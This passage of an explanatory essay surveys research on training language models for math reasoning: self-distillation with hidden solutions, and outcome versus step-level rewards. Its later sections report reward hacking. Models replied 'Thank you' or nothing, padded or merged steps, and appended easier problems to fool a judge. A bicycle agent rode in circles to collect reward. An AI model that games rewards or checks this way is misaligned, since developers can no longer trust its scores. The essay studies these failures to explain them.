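Kluger and DeNisi worried about learners who come to rely on help that later disappears. In this method, the student model never sees the solution, but it learns to match a copy that has seen it. Some student models wrote phrases such as "the given solution" during the test, although their prompts contained no solution.

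The scores are weaker evidence. On a thirty-question test, the drops amount to about three problems for the full solution and the plan, and one for the subproblems. In Du and colleagues' main experiment, ordinary OPSD averaged 65.9% over four competitions, the same as the untrained model.

Du and colleagues' analysis of individual tokens helps to explain both results. Only about 3% of the tokens had a large gap between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities, but those tokens made up more than half of the total gap. The researchers had the teacher continue writing from the points where it disagreed most with the student. Within 16 tokens, they counted 64 signs of a correction, such as "Wait—not necessarily", and 507 explicit references to the hidden information. Much of the strongest training signal therefore came from text the student would never see.

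### Revealing only the next reachable step

Du and colleagues' remedy is to show the teacher only as much of the solution as the student is ready to use. They turn each solution into a map of checkpoints that shows which results depend on which, and leave out the final answer. The student then attempts the problem, and a model judges which checkpoints the student reached. The teacher sees those checkpoints and any others whose prerequisites the student has met.

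In the algebra example, the checkpoints might be 5x − 10 = 3x + 8, then 2x − 10 = 8, then 2x = 18. A student that reached the second checkpoint and then subtracted 10 would get a teacher that had seen all three. A student that failed to expand the bracket would get a teacher that had seen only the first. On longer problems, this keeps the teacher from steering towards results that the student cannot yet derive.

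The method also treats the points of strongest disagreement differently. The teacher writes a continuation of a few tokens, and the student, without the hidden information, measures how surprising it is. If $L$ is the average surprise per token, the training signal at that point gets the weight

$$w = \frac{L}{\beta}\,e^{\,1 - L/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the level of surprise at which the weight peaks. With $\beta$ = 2.5, a surprise of 2.5 gets the full weight of 1, while surprises of 0.25 and 10 get about 0.25 and 0.20. A continuation the student already expects has little to teach it, and a very surprising one probably depends on the hidden text. In a check of 15,043 continuations, 91% of those with a surprise of 4 or more did refer to or rely on it.

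The full method averaged 72.5% over four competitions, compared with 68.4% for GRPO and 65.9% for ordinary OPSD. Across three of the competitions, students averaged 62.2% when their teacher saw the whole map and 68.9% when it saw only the reachable part. The difference is six problems in ninety, so the comparison needs repeating. But the information took the same form in both cases, which suggests that the amount revealed was part of the problem.

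### A perfect teacher that changes nothing

*PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) proves that a teacher can succeed every time and still have nothing to teach the student. In the proof, an answer is a string of $T$ zeros and ones, and a checker accepts it only if all the digits are the same. The student picks each digit by a fair coin toss. Two of the $2^T$ possible strings pass, so the student's chance of success is $2/2^T$, or one in four for strings of three digits.

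The teacher reads the student's completed string and predicts its last digit, with certainty, at every position. It would write 000 if the student wrote 010 and 111 if the student wrote 011, and it passes every time.

A student that has written only its first digit, a 0, could end up with 000, 001, 010 or 011, all equally likely. The teacher predicts 0 as the next digit in two of these cases and 1 in the other two. The student has to make one prediction for all four, and the one that minimises the KL loss is the average of the teacher's predictions, which is one half for each digit. The same is true at every position, because the last toss doesn't depend on the earlier ones. The student already predicted one half before training, so training leaves it unchanged. With ten digits, the teacher passes 100% of the time and the student about 0.2%.

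The general result behind this splits the loss in two:

$$\mathbb{E}[D(q \,\|\, \pi)] = \mathbb{E}[D(q \,\|\, \bar q)] + \mathbb{E}[D(\bar q \,\|\, \pi)]$$

Here $q$ is the teacher's prediction, $\bar q$ is its average over everything the student can't see, and $\pi$ is the student's prediction. Training can reduce only the second part. In the coin game, that part is already zero, while the first stays at log 2, about 0.69, at every position. So a large gap between teacher and student does not guarantee that the student can learn anything from it.

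The game is artificial, and its teacher sees different information for every answer the student writes. A worked solution normally stays the same for a given problem, so a student could in principle memorise the teacher's predictions for that problem, though this wouldn't help with new ones. The proof also describes a student that fails to improve, whereas Kim and colleagues found students that got worse.

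Averaging may help explain that too. Solutions to different problems use different numbers and methods, so much of their effect on how the model handles a new problem could cancel out. But nearly every solution makes the teacher less hesitant, so training would consistently discourage the model from writing "wait". This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it directly.

In Feng and colleagues' experiments, ordinary OPSD raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 38.6% to 42.8% across three competitions. Their method, which also trains the teacher and lets it read the student's whole attempt, reached 48.4%. Either change alone added less than one point to OPSD, so giving the teacher more information helped here, but only after the teacher was trained to use it.

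### How much the solution adds

The teacher often has another advantage besides seeing the solution. Qwen3 models have an optional thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. Zhao and colleagues' teacher used this mode, but the student did not. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) separated the two advantages by training some students with a thinking-mode teacher that saw only the problem.

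After 100 updates, with thinking mode off, these students scored higher than students whose teacher had the solution, by 1.4 points for the 1.7B model, 15.2 for the 4B and 8.6 for the 8B. The 1.4-point difference is small enough to be chance. After 20 updates, the students whose teacher had the solution had been ahead by one to two points. With thinking mode on, the differences were small and neither group was consistently ahead. Much of what looks like learning from solutions may therefore be a model learning to do without thinking mode what it could already do with it.

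The solution clearly helped the teacher, as these results for Qwen3-8B show.

| Task for the teacher | Problem only | With another problem's solution | With this problem's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving very hard problems | 0.0% | 1.4% | 58.6% |
| Recovering from an error in the student's work | 63.0% | 53.5% | 88.5% |

However, solving a problem is different from finding a student's mistake. For each model size, Qiu and Agarwal showed the teachers 200 pairs of partial answers, one correct so far and the other containing an error. With the solution in view, the teachers flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the answers with errors. The two larger models flagged fewer than they did without the solution. Some replies were unreadable and counted as wrong, but at least 79% were readable, so most of the failures were real.

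A worked solution doesn't show where the student's answer went wrong, so self-distillation relies on the teacher's predictions to do so. If the teacher can't recognise the error, there is little reason to expect its strongest corrections to fall in the right place. The test asked the teacher for a verdict in words, though, and its token predictions could in principle respond to an error that it fails to report. Qiu and Agarwal also checked this, and found that the gap between the teacher's and student's predictions mostly distinguished wrong answers from right ones no better than chance.

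When both copies used thinking mode, students trained to match a teacher that had seen the solution ended 1.9 to 3.6 points below the untrained models. A teacher that sees only the problem can't help here, because it starts out identical to the student and leaves no difference to train on. But students trained with a variant called Purified OPSD ended 0.7 to 1.9 points above the untrained models. This variant estimates which of the teacher's preferences come from the solution alone, independent of the problem, and discounts them. Showing the teacher the solution can therefore improve the student if training filters out some of the solution's effect on the teacher.

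Targeting corrections more precisely didn't solve the problem by itself. In a small pilot, GPT-5.6-Sol located the error in each wrong answer, and Qiu and Agarwal trained students on verified repairs that started from that point. The students learned to predict the repairs but were no better at recovering from errors than students trained with ordinary OPSD. Training only on repairs lowered scores across five competitions by 7.3 points for the 4B model and 2.4 for the 8B. The untrained models already solved 86% to 92% of the held-out questions, which left little room for improvement on those questions but doesn't explain the lower competition scores.

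### Richness, relevance and form

If too much detail causes the harm, giving the teacher shorter privileged information should work better. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained students with five kinds of teacher. One saw the full solution, which averaged 657 tokens. The other four saw the name of a strategy, a way to frame the problem, the problem's category (about 18 tokens), or only the final answer. The scores are averages over three competitions.

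| Teacher saw | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Strategy | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Framing | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Final answer | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

For the two larger models, the full solution did worst of the five, with a shortfall of at most 1.6 points, but every trained student still beat its untrained model. Those gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Tian and colleagues took the best of eight checkpoints for each competition and tested the untrained models once. The smallest model did best with the full solution, perhaps because it couldn't work out a method from a hint, though the experiment doesn't establish why.

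Zhang and colleagues found that the solution's level of detail mattered even less. They wrote six versions of each solution, from the bare answer to a full reasoning record of nearly 5,000 tokens, all with the same final answer. Each version improved Qwen3-1.7B by 2.2 to 3.1 points on held-out problems. A thinking-mode teacher that saw no solution improved it by 1.8 points.

Relevance also mattered surprisingly little. A teacher that saw the answer to a different problem still improved the student by 1.7 points. In Qiu and Agarwal's tests, the wrong solution either didn't help the teacher solve problems or made it worse at solving them, so the teacher's success is again a poor guide to how much the student gains. A second model, SmolLM3-3B, did benefit from relevant detail. After 50 updates, training with the complete record scored two points higher than training without a solution. By 100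 updates, every trained version had fallen below the untrained model, but the one trained with the complete record had fallen the least.

What the student wrote during training made a much clearer difference. When Zhang and colleagues had the student write long answers in thinking mode instead of short direct ones, training with each of the three versions of the solution they tried went from helping the student to harming it. The solutions, problems and final tests were unchanged. Thinking mode, answer length and the share of each answer that received targets all changed together, so it isn't clear which was responsible. The result still fits the harm Kim and colleagues found in models that already reasoned at length, which had the most useful hesitation to lose.

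Privileged information can still make the student worse when it leaves out the answer. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DOPD*, used hints that omitted the final answer and the detailed working. When only the teacher saw the hints, the student improved slightly faster at first, then got worse as its predictions narrowed. Their teacher was a separate, stronger model, so this is indirect evidence about self-distillation, but the early gain and late decline look much like those in Qiu and Agarwal's results.

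Robert and Qader conclude that privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it without the teacher. They rank the bare final answer as the riskiest kind, since it leaves the teacher with nothing to work out. Tian and colleagues' results don't support that ranking, because the answer alone worked about as well as the full solution for the two larger models. The reconstruction rule also doesn't easily explain the results from the teacher that saw an answer to the wrong problem.

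The strongest case for changing the form comes from an experiment by Kara and Ersoy that Robert and Qader describe. A critic model copied the correct steps of the student's answer word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones, in the student's style. Students whose teacher was given this version scored 5.3 points higher than students whose teacher was given the reference solution, and 16.1 points higher than students trained with GRPO. The rewritten answer changed the teacher's predictions only where the student had gone wrong, whereas the reference solution changed them at every token, including in steps that were already right. In the algebra example, the rewritten answer would keep the first two lines and correct the third to 2x = 18.

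This correction is more specific than a reference solution, and it worked better. But the critic has to find the mistake before it can rewrite the mistake, and self-distillation was originally attractive because it needed no second model to judge the student's work.

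## What step-level rewards add to outcome rewards

A process reward gives the model less information than a rewritten answer does, because it scores each step without showing what should replace a bad one. It still needs a judge that can find the mistake. Using that judge makes sense only if the model learns something from step scores that it wouldn't learn from a check of the final answer.

Suppose the only mistake in a ten-step solution is at step 7, and the last three steps follow properly from it. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which steps deserve credit or blame. An outcome reward can't solve it from one answer alone, because it penalises all ten steps equally. A process reward can single out step 7, although *DeepSeekMath*'s summing rule would also penalise the steps before it.

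### How repeated attempts locate the mistake

Outcome rewards do better when the model attempts the same problem many times. Suppose eight attempts share their first six steps word for word. Four of them then get step 7 right and succeed, and the other four make the error and fail. The successful attempts have an advantage of +1 and the failed ones −1. The updates to the shared steps cancel out, because four attempts raise the probability of those steps and four lower it by the same amount. The net update therefore starts at step 7, where it makes the correct version more likely and the faulty version less likely, even though nobody marked that step.

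Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that this happens in general. They treat any stretch of text that several attempts share as a step, and give it the advantage

$$A_{\text{step}} = \frac{\text{mean reward of the attempts that share it} - \text{mean reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

Training on these step-level advantages produces the same update as ordinary GRPO with an outcome reward. The proof assumes that the optimiser uses each batch of answers for only one update and that every token counts equally, however long its answer is.

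This matters only when attempts overlap. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics in groups of six, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no useful overlap. That figure overstates how much credit assignment GRPO does, because two attempts that share only their opening words count as overlapping. If the model words step 1 differently in every attempt, nothing after that point can cancel within the group. However, the overlap grew considerably during training.

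The hidden process reward also has a flaw, which Sullivan and Koller illustrate with a group of six attempts, three of which share an opening. One of those three earns a reward of 1 and the other two earn 0, while the remaining three attempts earn 0.5 each. The shared opening averages 0.33, below the group's 0.42, so GRPO makes it less likely even though it begins the best answer in the group. The update against the opening is also three times as strong as it would be if only one attempt contained it. Sullivan and Koller's correction divides the update for each token by the number of attempts that share it.

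Across five mathematics benchmarks, their Qwen-based model averaged 51.8% before training, 48.4% after ordinary GRPO and 55.8% after the corrected version. Chance could explain the drop in the average, but it is a less likely explanation for the drops of more than six points on each of two larger benchmarks. In a second pair of runs, with a penalty for drifting from the original model, ordinary GRPO reached 53.9% and the corrected version 57.4%. Training on outcomes alone can therefore also leave a model worse than it started, so a process-trained model that falls below its starting point isn't necessarily evidence against finer feedback.

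### The first comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task, school-level word problems. They counted wrong final answers and, among the right answers, those reached with a faulty step. One model correctly worked out that a man uses 12 face masks every two days, but its reasoning included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

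Each system in the table generated 96 solutions to each problem and selected one, by majority vote in the first two rows and with a reward model in the last two.

| What the model learned from | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions that reached the right answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then a reward model trained on outcomes | 12.7% | 3.4% |
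| Human-written solutions, then a reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Human-written solutions train a model on every step, so they count as process-based feedback. Training on them barely changed the share of wrong answers but led to far fewer faulty steps. They would therefore have helped a developer building a mathematics tutor much more than one who cares only about final answers.

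The last two rows are closer to the choice developers face now. In both, the model trained further on solutions that a reward model had scored highly. Whether that reward model had learned from outcomes or from human judgements of steps made no measurable difference, because the human raters disagreed too much for the gap between 3.4% and 3.8% to be meaningful. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two kinds of feedback, since the step-trained reward model started from the parameters of an outcome-trained one.

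Outcome labels did so well because the reward model trained on them had learned to recognise bad steps. Its training data labelled each step only by whether the final answer was right, yet its predictions matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier than solving the problem to check the final answer.

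They also warn that this may apply only to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the warning. It trained judges by rewarding only their final verdicts, then tested how well they found the first error. The judges improved by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on agent tasks, less than in mathematics. Agents often fail because they omit a necessary action, and in those cases there may be no faulty step to find.

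The most famous result in favour of process feedback comes from OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023). OpenAI trained a process reward model (PRM) on 800,000 human judgements of single steps. Using the PRM, its system solved 78% of a representative subset of MATH, a set of competition problems. The PRM beat a reward model trained on outcomes, and its lead grew with the number of solutions sampled per problem.

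But OpenAI measured selection, in which the model wrote many solutions to each problem and the PRM picked one. Selection doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't make the model better or worse. The 78% is good evidence that step judgements can produce a more reliable judge, but it doesn't show what happens to a model trained on the judge's scores.

### When outcomes contain enough information

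Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask whether outcome rewards inherently require much more data than step-level rewards. They start with a fixed set of recorded attempts, each with only a total reward. Their method estimates a reward for each step so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible, then uses these estimates in place of the missing step-level rewards.

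An obvious worry is that errors could cancel. If the estimate for step 2 is 0.5 too high and the estimate for step 5 is 0.5 too low, the total is still right. Jia and colleagues show that such errors can't stay hidden when different attempts pass through the same intermediate points. For example, if two ways of starting a problem both lead to 2x = 18, and attempts continue from there in several ways, comparing their totals reveals how much the two openings differ. Their main theorem bounds the remaining error:

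$$\text{error} \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

The error is the gap between a policy's true average reward and the average calculated from the estimated step rewards. $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ is the number of recorded attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio of how often the policy takes an action at a given point to how often the recorded attempts did.

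For the same guarantee, $N$ has to grow with the cube of $H$. Twice as many steps require eight times as many attempts, and ten times as many steps require a thousand times as many. "No harder, up to polynomial factors" allows for this growth. A factor of a thousand could matter a great deal to a developer, but exponential growth would be worse. Suppose each of ten steps offers two options, the choice was random in the recorded attempts, and the new policy always takes the first. If earlier choices don't affect the later situation, $C$ is only 2, because the recorded attempts took the first option half the time. A theorem that required coverage of whole attempts would have to use 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

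Language models don't fit this picture well. At each token, a model's situation includes everything it has written so far, so two attempts that differ in one early word never reach the same situation again. $C$ is then 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of coverage essentially reduces to coverage of whole attempts when models choose one token at a time. The theorem still holds, but it may require an impossible amount of data.

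The theorem covers only data fixed in advance, whereas GRPO samples new answers as the model changes, a case Jia and colleagues leave for future work. They show how much data would be enough for a suitable algorithm, but GRPO may not use its data as well. They suggest that if process feedback does work better in practice, the likely cause is a weakness in current algorithms. Because the theorem compares outcome rewards with true step rewards, it doesn't show whether inaccurate step scores do harm.

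### Rewarding progress

Step rewards can also change which behaviour earns the most. Jia and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen when a step is rewarded for how much it changes the chance of success. If some policy would finish the problem correctly 30% of the time before a step and 60% of the time after it, the step earns 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3.

Here are two invented attempts at a problem where the chance of success starts at 0.3.

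| Attempt | Chance of success after each step | Reward for progress | Total progress | Total of the chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | 0.2, 0.2, 1 | −0.1, 0, +0.8 | +0.7 | 1.4 |
| Fails | 0.6, 0.9, 0 | +0.3, +0.3, −0.9 | −0.3 | 1.5 |

The total progress is always the final result, 1 or 0, minus the starting chance of success. Every successful attempt therefore scores exactly 1 more than every failed one, as it would with an outcome reward. This holds whichever policy supplies the chances, because the intermediate ones cancel. Rewarding the chances themselves is riskier. In this example, the failed attempt would earn more because its chance of success stayed high for longer. Jia and colleagues construct a case where the best policy under such rewards falls short of the true best by at least a third of the maximum possible reward.

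*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a general condition under which step rewards preserve the best behaviour. The condition depends on the total reward that each action leads to, not on the action's own score. A score based only on an agent's latest observation can violate this condition because it leaves out earlier evidence that changes what the agent should do.

If rewards for progress have the same best policy as outcome rewards, their advantage must be that training reaches that policy faster or more reliably. The failed attempt in the table had two good steps before its mistake. An outcome reward makes all three steps less likely, whereas a reward for progress reinforces the two good ones, so the model is more likely to start that way again and perhaps finish correctly.

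In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) trained models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics. Adding rewards for progress to outcome rewards raised accuracy by more than 7% and cut the number of training samples needed to about a sixth. Earlier automated process reward models had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%.

The benefit of step-level rewards depends heavily on which policy completes the solutions. If the model being trained completes them, rewards for progress add nothing on average, because outcome training already favours each step according to how much it improves the model's own chance of success. A very strong policy is little better, because it might succeed 98% of the time before and after a step that merely restates the question, and just as often after a bad step. A very weak policy fails after good and bad steps alike. Setlur and colleagues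 therefore look for a policy that succeeds more often after the model's good steps than after its bad ones. The 2-billion-parameter model worked best for both sizes of model being trained, even though those models soon became better at mathematics than it was.

Measuring progress also takes a lot of compute. If the estimated success rate rises from 0.3 to 0.6, based on ten completions before a step and ten after it, the standard error of the difference is about 0.21, so a useful step could easily seem useless. Reducing that error to 0.05 would take about 180 completions before each step and another 180 after it. Setlur and colleagues instead trained a model to predict progress, which takes much less compute to run but can make systematic errors.

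Their results include another case where the coarser feedback did worse than no further training. With 64 or more attempts at each problem, the 2-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes solved fewer problems than the fine-tuned model had before reinforcement learning, probably because its answers had become less varied. The version trained on progress stayed more than 7% ahead of the outcome-trained one for every number of attempts up to 128.

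*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) reports a similar advantage in robotics. Its process reward also provably doesn't change which policy is best, and some robot policies trained about twice as fast with it. In many cases, the robots learned tasks that they had failed to learn from outcome rewards alone.

### Progress in people

Kluger and DeNisi examined what sounds like much the same kind of feedback in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996). They coded whether feedback told people how their performance had changed since earlier attempts, and called this velocity feedback. The average $d$ was 0.55 with this information and 0.28 without it. By the same rough calculation as before, about 28% of the effects would be negative with it and 38% without.

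Velocity feedback describes a change in overall performance, so the finding that it helps people isn't evidence for rewarding steps. A typist who hears that she has gone from 40 to 45 words a minute since last week doesn't learn which keystrokes made her faster. The nearest equivalent for a model would be comparing its success rate with last week's, but GRPO compares answers only within the current group. Kluger and DeNisi think velocity feedback works by drawing attention to the task. A reward update doesn't depend on the model's attention in that sense, so their explanation doesn't carry over either. Both findings support measuring change rather than a level, but probably for unrelated reasons.

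### Long tasks

Credit assignment should get harder as tasks get longer. An agent may take dozens of turns to find a file, edit it and test the result, then receive a single reward of 0. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes outcome-only feedback as sparser and noisier per step as tasks lengthen, and says this is why process feedback has become a central concern. One study it covers found that smaller models benefit from rewards introduced in stages.

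Outcome rewards fall short most clearly when every attempt fails, because GRPO then produces no update. *ZeroVLN* (2026) trains navigation agents with extra rewards for making progress, discovering information and first entering the goal area. Suppose four failed attempts receive progress rewards of 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. Their advantages are about +1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1, so the agent can learn from the attempt that made the most progress.

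Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that developers should first try sampling more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $n$ attempts contains both a success and a failure with probability

$$P = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

For a hard task with $p$ = 0.05, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 34% with 8 attempts and 81% with 32. Larger groups of attempts can therefore provide a signal without anyone judging the steps.

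Researchers trained Qwen3-14B with groups of 32 on 90 tasks from AppWorld, where agents write code to operate everyday apps. The reward was 1 if the finished task passed every test and 0 otherwise. On new tasks, the model's success rate rose from 22.8% to 79.5%, and to 83.2% when it could take more turns. The same approach raised Qwen3.5-9B from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Fairly small models can evidently learn long tasks from outcome rewards alone.

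Pu and colleagues then changed one part of the AppWorld training at a time. These are the changes most relevant to feedback.

| Change | Effect on success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | −16.4 points |
| Leaving out the hardest tasks | −6.0 points |
| Partial credit instead of all or nothing | −1.8 points |

The paper concludes that partial credit mainly compensates for sampling too little. Partial credit scored 1.8 points lower than the all-or-nothing reward, but each variation had only one run, so the difference could be chance. Even a real difference would mean only that the model improved less, since it still finished far above its untrained level.

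Partial credit in this experiment was the share of final tests that the agent passed. An agent that passed four of five tests got 0.8 for the whole attempt, including any turns that caused the fifth to fail. This score gives more detail about the outcome but doesn't identify which turns caused the failure, so the experiment can't show that step-level rewards are unnecessary. Some of the earlier AppWorld systems with finer credit assignment scored between 45.6% and 72.6%, but they used other base models and setups, so their scores can't show whether step-level rewards are necessary either.

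The case for sampling more attempts also depends on the model already succeeding sometimes. Before training, Qwen3-14B solved 58.9% of the standard test tasks in at least one of four attempts when given the larger allowance of turns. During training, groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about ten updates. Even so, each update used 2,880 attempts, and the full run of 90 updates used about 259,000. If the model succeeded only once in a thousand attempts, a group of 32 would contain a success about 3% of the time, and an 80% chance of at least one success would require about 1,600 attempts per task.

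The case for step-level rewards is strongest when the model never succeeds, because no group size helps. But the judge's scores then determine the whole update, and there are no successful attempts to counteract the judge's mistakes.

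## How step-level rewards make a model worse

A process reward model (PRM) can score every step sensibly and still make a model worse if training combines the scores badly. Suppose a PRM rates steps from 0 to 1. One solution has three good steps, rated 0.9 each. Another has five filler steps, such as restating the question, rated 0.8 each, followed by a fatal mistake rated 0.1. Here are four ways to turn these ratings into a score for the whole solution.

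| Rule | Three good steps | Five filler steps and a fatal mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Product | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Only summing the step rewards gives the wrong solution a higher score, because every acceptable step adds to the total and the mistake subtracts nothing. Reinforcement learning normally sums rewards, which makes sense in a game where points accumulate. Summing suits mathematics less well, because one mistake can make all the other steps worthless.

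### Summing the scores

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared summing step scores with taking their minimum. They trained a PRM on OpenAI's human judgements of single steps, then used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had averaged 39.5% on five mathematics benchmarks before this training. With summed scores, training collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 the average had dropped to about 30%, leaving the model worse than when it started. Adding a reward for correct final answers did not prevent the collapse.

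One training example shows how step-level rewards made the model worse. The model's answer had three planning steps followed by six steps of a flawed solution. Summing the scores from each step to the end gave the planning steps advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and gave all six solution steps negative advantages. Training therefore taught the model to plan without going on to solve the problem.

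Their alternative, PURE, gives every step up to and including the worst one the worst step's score, and gives the later steps zero. To do this without rewriting the training code, they multiply each step's score $r_i$ by a weight:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

With $T$ = 0.1, the value used in the paper, the fatal mistake in the example above gets over 99% of the weight, so the weighted scores add up to about 0.10. When only the three good steps are present, they share the weight equally, and their weighted scores add up to 0.90.

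The table shows average scores on the five benchmarks. In the last column, the model received step scores on every problem and had its final answer checked on a tenth of them.

| Base model | Untrained | Final answers only | Step scores only (minimum) | Step scores and some answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
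| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Under the minimum rule, training with step scores did not make the model worse, and it worked about as well as training with outcome rewards. On one benchmark, it reached the same accuracy with only about 30% as many updates.

The 53.3% is less impressive than it looks because most of that model's gain came from one short competition, AMC 2023, where it scored 82.5% when trained with both kinds of reward and 60.0% with either alone. Across the other four benchmarks, the three trained versions were within one point of each other. The gains for the other two base models were smaller but depended less on one test, so checking a few answers probably does help.

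These scores also come from the best checkpoint saved during each run. With step scores alone, the minimum rule only delayed reward hacking. Around update 270, the share of correct final answers dropped sharply while the process reward kept rising. Cheng and colleagues saw this problem in every run that relied on the PRM alone. The model had learned to reply "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Their PRM processes text from left to right, so it scores these words before it can detect that no solution follows. The minimum rule doesn't prevent this, because these replies contain no incorrect mathematics to penalize.

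Process rewards don't cause every collapse. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards and also rewarded correct answers. Training went well until update 361, when the model began producing long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct. The model collapsed within five updates. The PRM could in principle have caught the repetition, but its training data contained no similar responses.

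### Padding and shrinking

Averaging gives the right order in the first table, but a model can raise its average by splitting the easy steps. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried a reward that invites this:

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

Here $k$ is the number of steps the judge marks correct, $n$ is the total number of steps, and $y$ is 1 if the judge accepts the whole solution and 0 otherwise.

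Suppose four failed attempts at the earlier equation each have three correct steps and one wrong one. Each gets a reward of 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30. If one attempt splits each correct step in two, six of its seven steps are correct and its reward rises to 0.34. The difference is tiny, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is also tiny. As a result, the padded attempt gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the only right answer in a group of four would get.

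The model learned to exploit this loophole. It solved one problem in 19 steps at update 80 but took 39 steps by update 270, splitting simple additions into several calculations. This reward did worse than the other three that Rahman and colleagues tried. A model trained with one of those, which used only the judge's verdict on the whole solution, averaged 41.1% on three tests, compared with about 30% before reinforcement learning. They don't report that padding took the model below its starting point, so the result is best read as a shortfall relative to the other rewards.

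Another formula, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, had the opposite effect. A correct step earned 0.1 in a ten-step solution and 1 in a one-step solution, so the model learned to put its whole solution inside a single pair of step markers. The judge still tried to divide the text into steps, but it usually marked the first part correct, which was enough to earn the reward.

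The best result, 44.0%, came from a formula that skips any step where the judge's mark disagrees with its overall verdict, so training doesn't penalise a correct step in a failed solution or reinforce a faulty step in a successful one. This beat training on the overall verdict alone by about three points, so marking individual steps did help. But without a penalty for extra steps, the formula led to longer and longer solutions, because the judge found few of the errors in long ones.

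The most damaging exploit worked with or without step-level scores. When Rahman and colleagues set no rules for the format of an answer, models attempted the assigned problem and then added a different one that they could already solve. The judge assessed the added problem and gave full marks, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. Models also exploited a judge that gave only an overall verdict, but took longer to do so. Requiring exactly one final answer, with nothing after it, removed this loophole.

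Longer written working can also accompany better answers. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. A program set the process reward by comparing the model's calculations with those in a reference solution, so no process reward model (PRM) was needed. The right-hand column shows how many of 45 sample solutions had valid reasoning.

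| Reward | Correct answers | Solutions with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 25 of 45 |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 18 of 45 |
| Process only | 63.7% | 10 of 45 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 27 of 45 |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | Not reported |

Process rewards gave the most right answers and the worst reasoning. Solutions became longer, despite a penalty for excessive length, and often contradicted themselves. The drop in valid reasoning is absolute harm to the very thing that process rewards are meant to improve, although 45 solutions is a small sample. Adding a little outcome reward largely removed the problem. But adding a little process reward to an outcome reward lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, a shortfall that Palandye and colleagues attribute to conflicting signals. (They tested the untrained model without letting it write out its working, so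 its 33.1% understates what it could do.)

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Step rewards can also change which behaviour earns the most, even when every score is accurate. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

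In the university lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) uses a short path to illustrate the problem. An agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If it also gets a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction, a move forward earns 2 points overall and a move back loses 1, so going back and forth earns 1 point per round trip. An agent that does this for long enough will earn more than one that reaches the goal.

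Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to design a bonus without this flaw. The designer gives each situation $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising it is. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns a bonus of

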